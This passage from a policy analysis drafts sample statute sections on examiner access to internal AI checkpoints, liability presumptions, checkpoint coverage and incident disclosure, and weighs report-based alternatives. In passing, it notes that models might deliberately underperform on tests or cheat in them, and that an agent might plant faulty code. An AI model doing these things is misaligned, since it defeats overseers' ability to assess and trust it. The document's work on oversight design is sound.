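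These limits could still apply if a private examiner did the work. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

Voluntary enrollment helps because a developer can consent to a search. Courts may still object if the government makes a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, so the statute should limit the examiner's power to what the examination needs. It should also include a quick appeal:

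> (f) A developer that objects to a request has two business days to ask a judge to review it. The judge shall decide within five business days, and the developer need not comply until then. If the developer still refuses, the examiner shall assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

A legislature that compels access should also provide for warrants under a neutral inspection plan. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's requirement that developers hand over a model's weights could face a Fourth Amendment challenge if they had no way to contest it before complying.

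### Why protection for internal models alone is too weak

Checkpoint A has no customers, so the customer trust that a certificate earns matters little for it. Its users are employees, who do not choose a model by its certificate, and the people it might harm have no dealings with the developer. The problem could grow if companies cut back on releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the research organization Apollo Research, argues that they may increasingly do so to gain a competitive advantage.

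Protection from lawsuits over internal use may not give a developer enough reason to enroll either. Suppose the developer sees a 2% chance each year of a $50 million claim over an internal model, an expected cost of $1 million a year. If an examination halved that cost, it would save $500,000, about the price of a single examination at the lowest level. The developer would also have to accept the security risk and the chance of an unfavorable finding.

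The expected savings from legal protection are much larger for a product with millions of users than for an internal model. The statute can use this difference by protecting released and internal models together, and withdrawing all protection if the developer hides any model.

> Section 4. In a lawsuit over damage that a covered model caused, the court shall presume that an enrolled developer took reasonable care if:
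> (a) the examiner had finished examining the model before the conduct that caused the damage;
> (b) the developer had made every correction that the examiner required by then; and
> (c) the developer has given the plaintiff the examiner's findings and the relevant logs.
> The plaintiff may overcome the presumption with clear and convincing evidence. The presumption does not apply to death or bodily injury, or to a lawsuit by the state.
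>
> Section 5. A developer that knowingly uses a covered model without registering it, or denies the examiner access in violation of a judge's order, loses the presumption for all its models for two years.

Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than civil cases usually require, and without it the presumption would do little for developers. Some victims would lose claims they would otherwise win, but in return every victim would get records that the developer now controls. A company in the position of the April victim might well prefer the records, because without them it may not be able to prove anything.

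Lawyers for consumers could fairly object that section 4 weakens claims over ordinary products to give overseers access to internal models. The exception for bodily injury protects claims in the worst cases, but many other claims would still be weakened. A legislature that found this tradeoff unacceptable could offer other benefits to the company as a whole. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that developers could be more transparent with governments in exchange for energy and help with security. A state could also accept the examination in place of an annual audit under a law like SB 315.

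*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* mentions another approach, which is to restrict a developer's releases until it shows that its internal systems comply with the rules. This would not limit anyone's claims, and it would protect victims better than section 4 does. But it would need a compulsory law, and it would have no effect on a company that planned to release nothing.

### Later checkpoints and earlier harms

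An examination describes a model at one point in its development. Brundage and colleagues propose that approval should lapse when the facts it was based on change, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger this.

> Section 6. An examination also covers a later checkpoint for 90 days after the examination ends if the developer has registered the checkpoint and, compared with the examined model, the checkpoint has:
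> (a) safeguards at least as strong;
> (b) no wider permissions; and
> (c) no score on the agency's tests that exceeds the examined model's score by more than the agency's margin.

The comparison is always with the examined model, so small changes cannot add up as they could under SB 3444. Suppose the margin is five points and each new checkpoint gains three. If the developer could compare each checkpoint with the one before it, ten updates would add 30 points without a new examination. Under section 6, the second update would be six points above the examined model and need its own examination.

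Section 6 sets no limit on the amount of further training because that amount is a poor measure of risk. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing, while a long training run might barely change its behavior. Test scores can also mislead, since a model might underperform on purpose or improve at something the tests do not measure. The 90-day limit is meant to catch changes that the other conditions miss.

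The statute also has to deal with harm that happened before anyone examined the model.

> Section 7. An examination gives no protection for conduct that took place before it ended. If an enrolled developer learns that one of its models has harmed someone, it shall tell the victim and the examiner within 72 hours, regardless of when the harm occurred.

Protection would cover only conduct after the examination ends. Otherwise, a developer could wait until something went wrong before inviting the examiner in. If an agent planted faulty code before the examination ended, the developer would have no protection, even if the code did its damage afterward. The 2025 versions of SB 813 instead use the date of the injury.

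The duty to tell the victim is unusual among these texts. It matters because neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. The duty might discourage a developer with a bad history from enrolling, since its past victims could then sue. A legislature could reduce this deterrent by letting the developer keep its enrollment after such a disclosure, but it should not cancel the victims' claims.

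### The worked timeline under the sample statute

Suppose the developer has enrolled, staff begin using Checkpoint A at the start of February, and the examiner immediately asks for access. The examination of A ends in early March, and that of Checkpoint B ends on June 30.

| Month | What happens under the sample statute |
|---|---|
| February | The developer registers Checkpoint A before staff use it, and the examiner gets access within three business days |
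| April | After the first harm, the examiner gets access within 24 hours and the victim gets notice within 72 hours of the developer learning of the harm |
| June | The examiner tests Checkpoint B with and without its safeguards |
| July | The release of B requires no new examination |
| August | The developer registers Variant C and lists its differences from B |
| October | The examiner and the victim have the same rights as in April |

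In April, the developer benefits from the presumption if it has made the corrections that the examiner required in March. The victim can still win by showing clearly that the developer was careless, and can use the logs as evidence. If the examiner had been too busy to look at A until May, the case would be an ordinary negligence claim. That seems harsh on a developer that did everything right, and it is a strong reason to fund enough examiners before offering the presumption.

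In the October case, the developer has no presumption unless the examiner has examined C itself. If C has weaker safeguards or wider permissions than B, the examination of B never covered it. If C is almost the same as B, that examination covered it only until September 28, when the 90 days ended. The developer therefore has a reason to request an examination in August, before anything has gone wrong.

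If the developer had concealed C, it would lose the presumption for B as well, just as customers were starting to use B. But all of this assumes that the developer enrolled. A company that did not enroll would have only its existing duties under laws such as SB 53.

### The case for reports without access

A legislature might reasonably decide that the drawbacks of access outweigh its benefits, and require better reports instead. Reports can cover every model a company uses, without exposing model weights to outsiders or relying on scarce examiners. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because the developer's own teams know its systems best.

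Delaney and colleagues propose that the developer write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing why that use is safe. The report would cover means, motive and opportunity for both misbehavior by the model and misuse by an insider. For Checkpoint A, this could include how well the model performs AI research, whether it has cheated in tests, and which systems it can change. The section on insiders would go to the regulator in confidence, because publishing it could help someone plan a theft.

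Such a report would be far more useful than the brief summaries that SB 53 requires. It would contain specific claims, and a false one could violate the ban on misleading statements. A company could have its internal auditors check the report first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, which is more access than most outsiders could expect.

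Reports are limited to what the developer knows and chooses to include. A regulator reading Anthropic's reports before the company searched its old test records would have learned nothing about its first three incidents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that a regulator with only summaries cannot independently check them.

Giving overseers access to checkpoints after a serious incident would be a useful middle course. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said after the 2026 incidents that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into internal deployments. A law along these lines could require developers to report in detail on every model in internal use and keep their checkpoints, and could let an examiner run a model after it has caused harm.

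That would cost much less than examining models in advance, and it would have let investigators run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it would not prevent the first harm. A state with few qualified examiners should probably still start there, because a right to examine every new model is of little use without people to do the examining.
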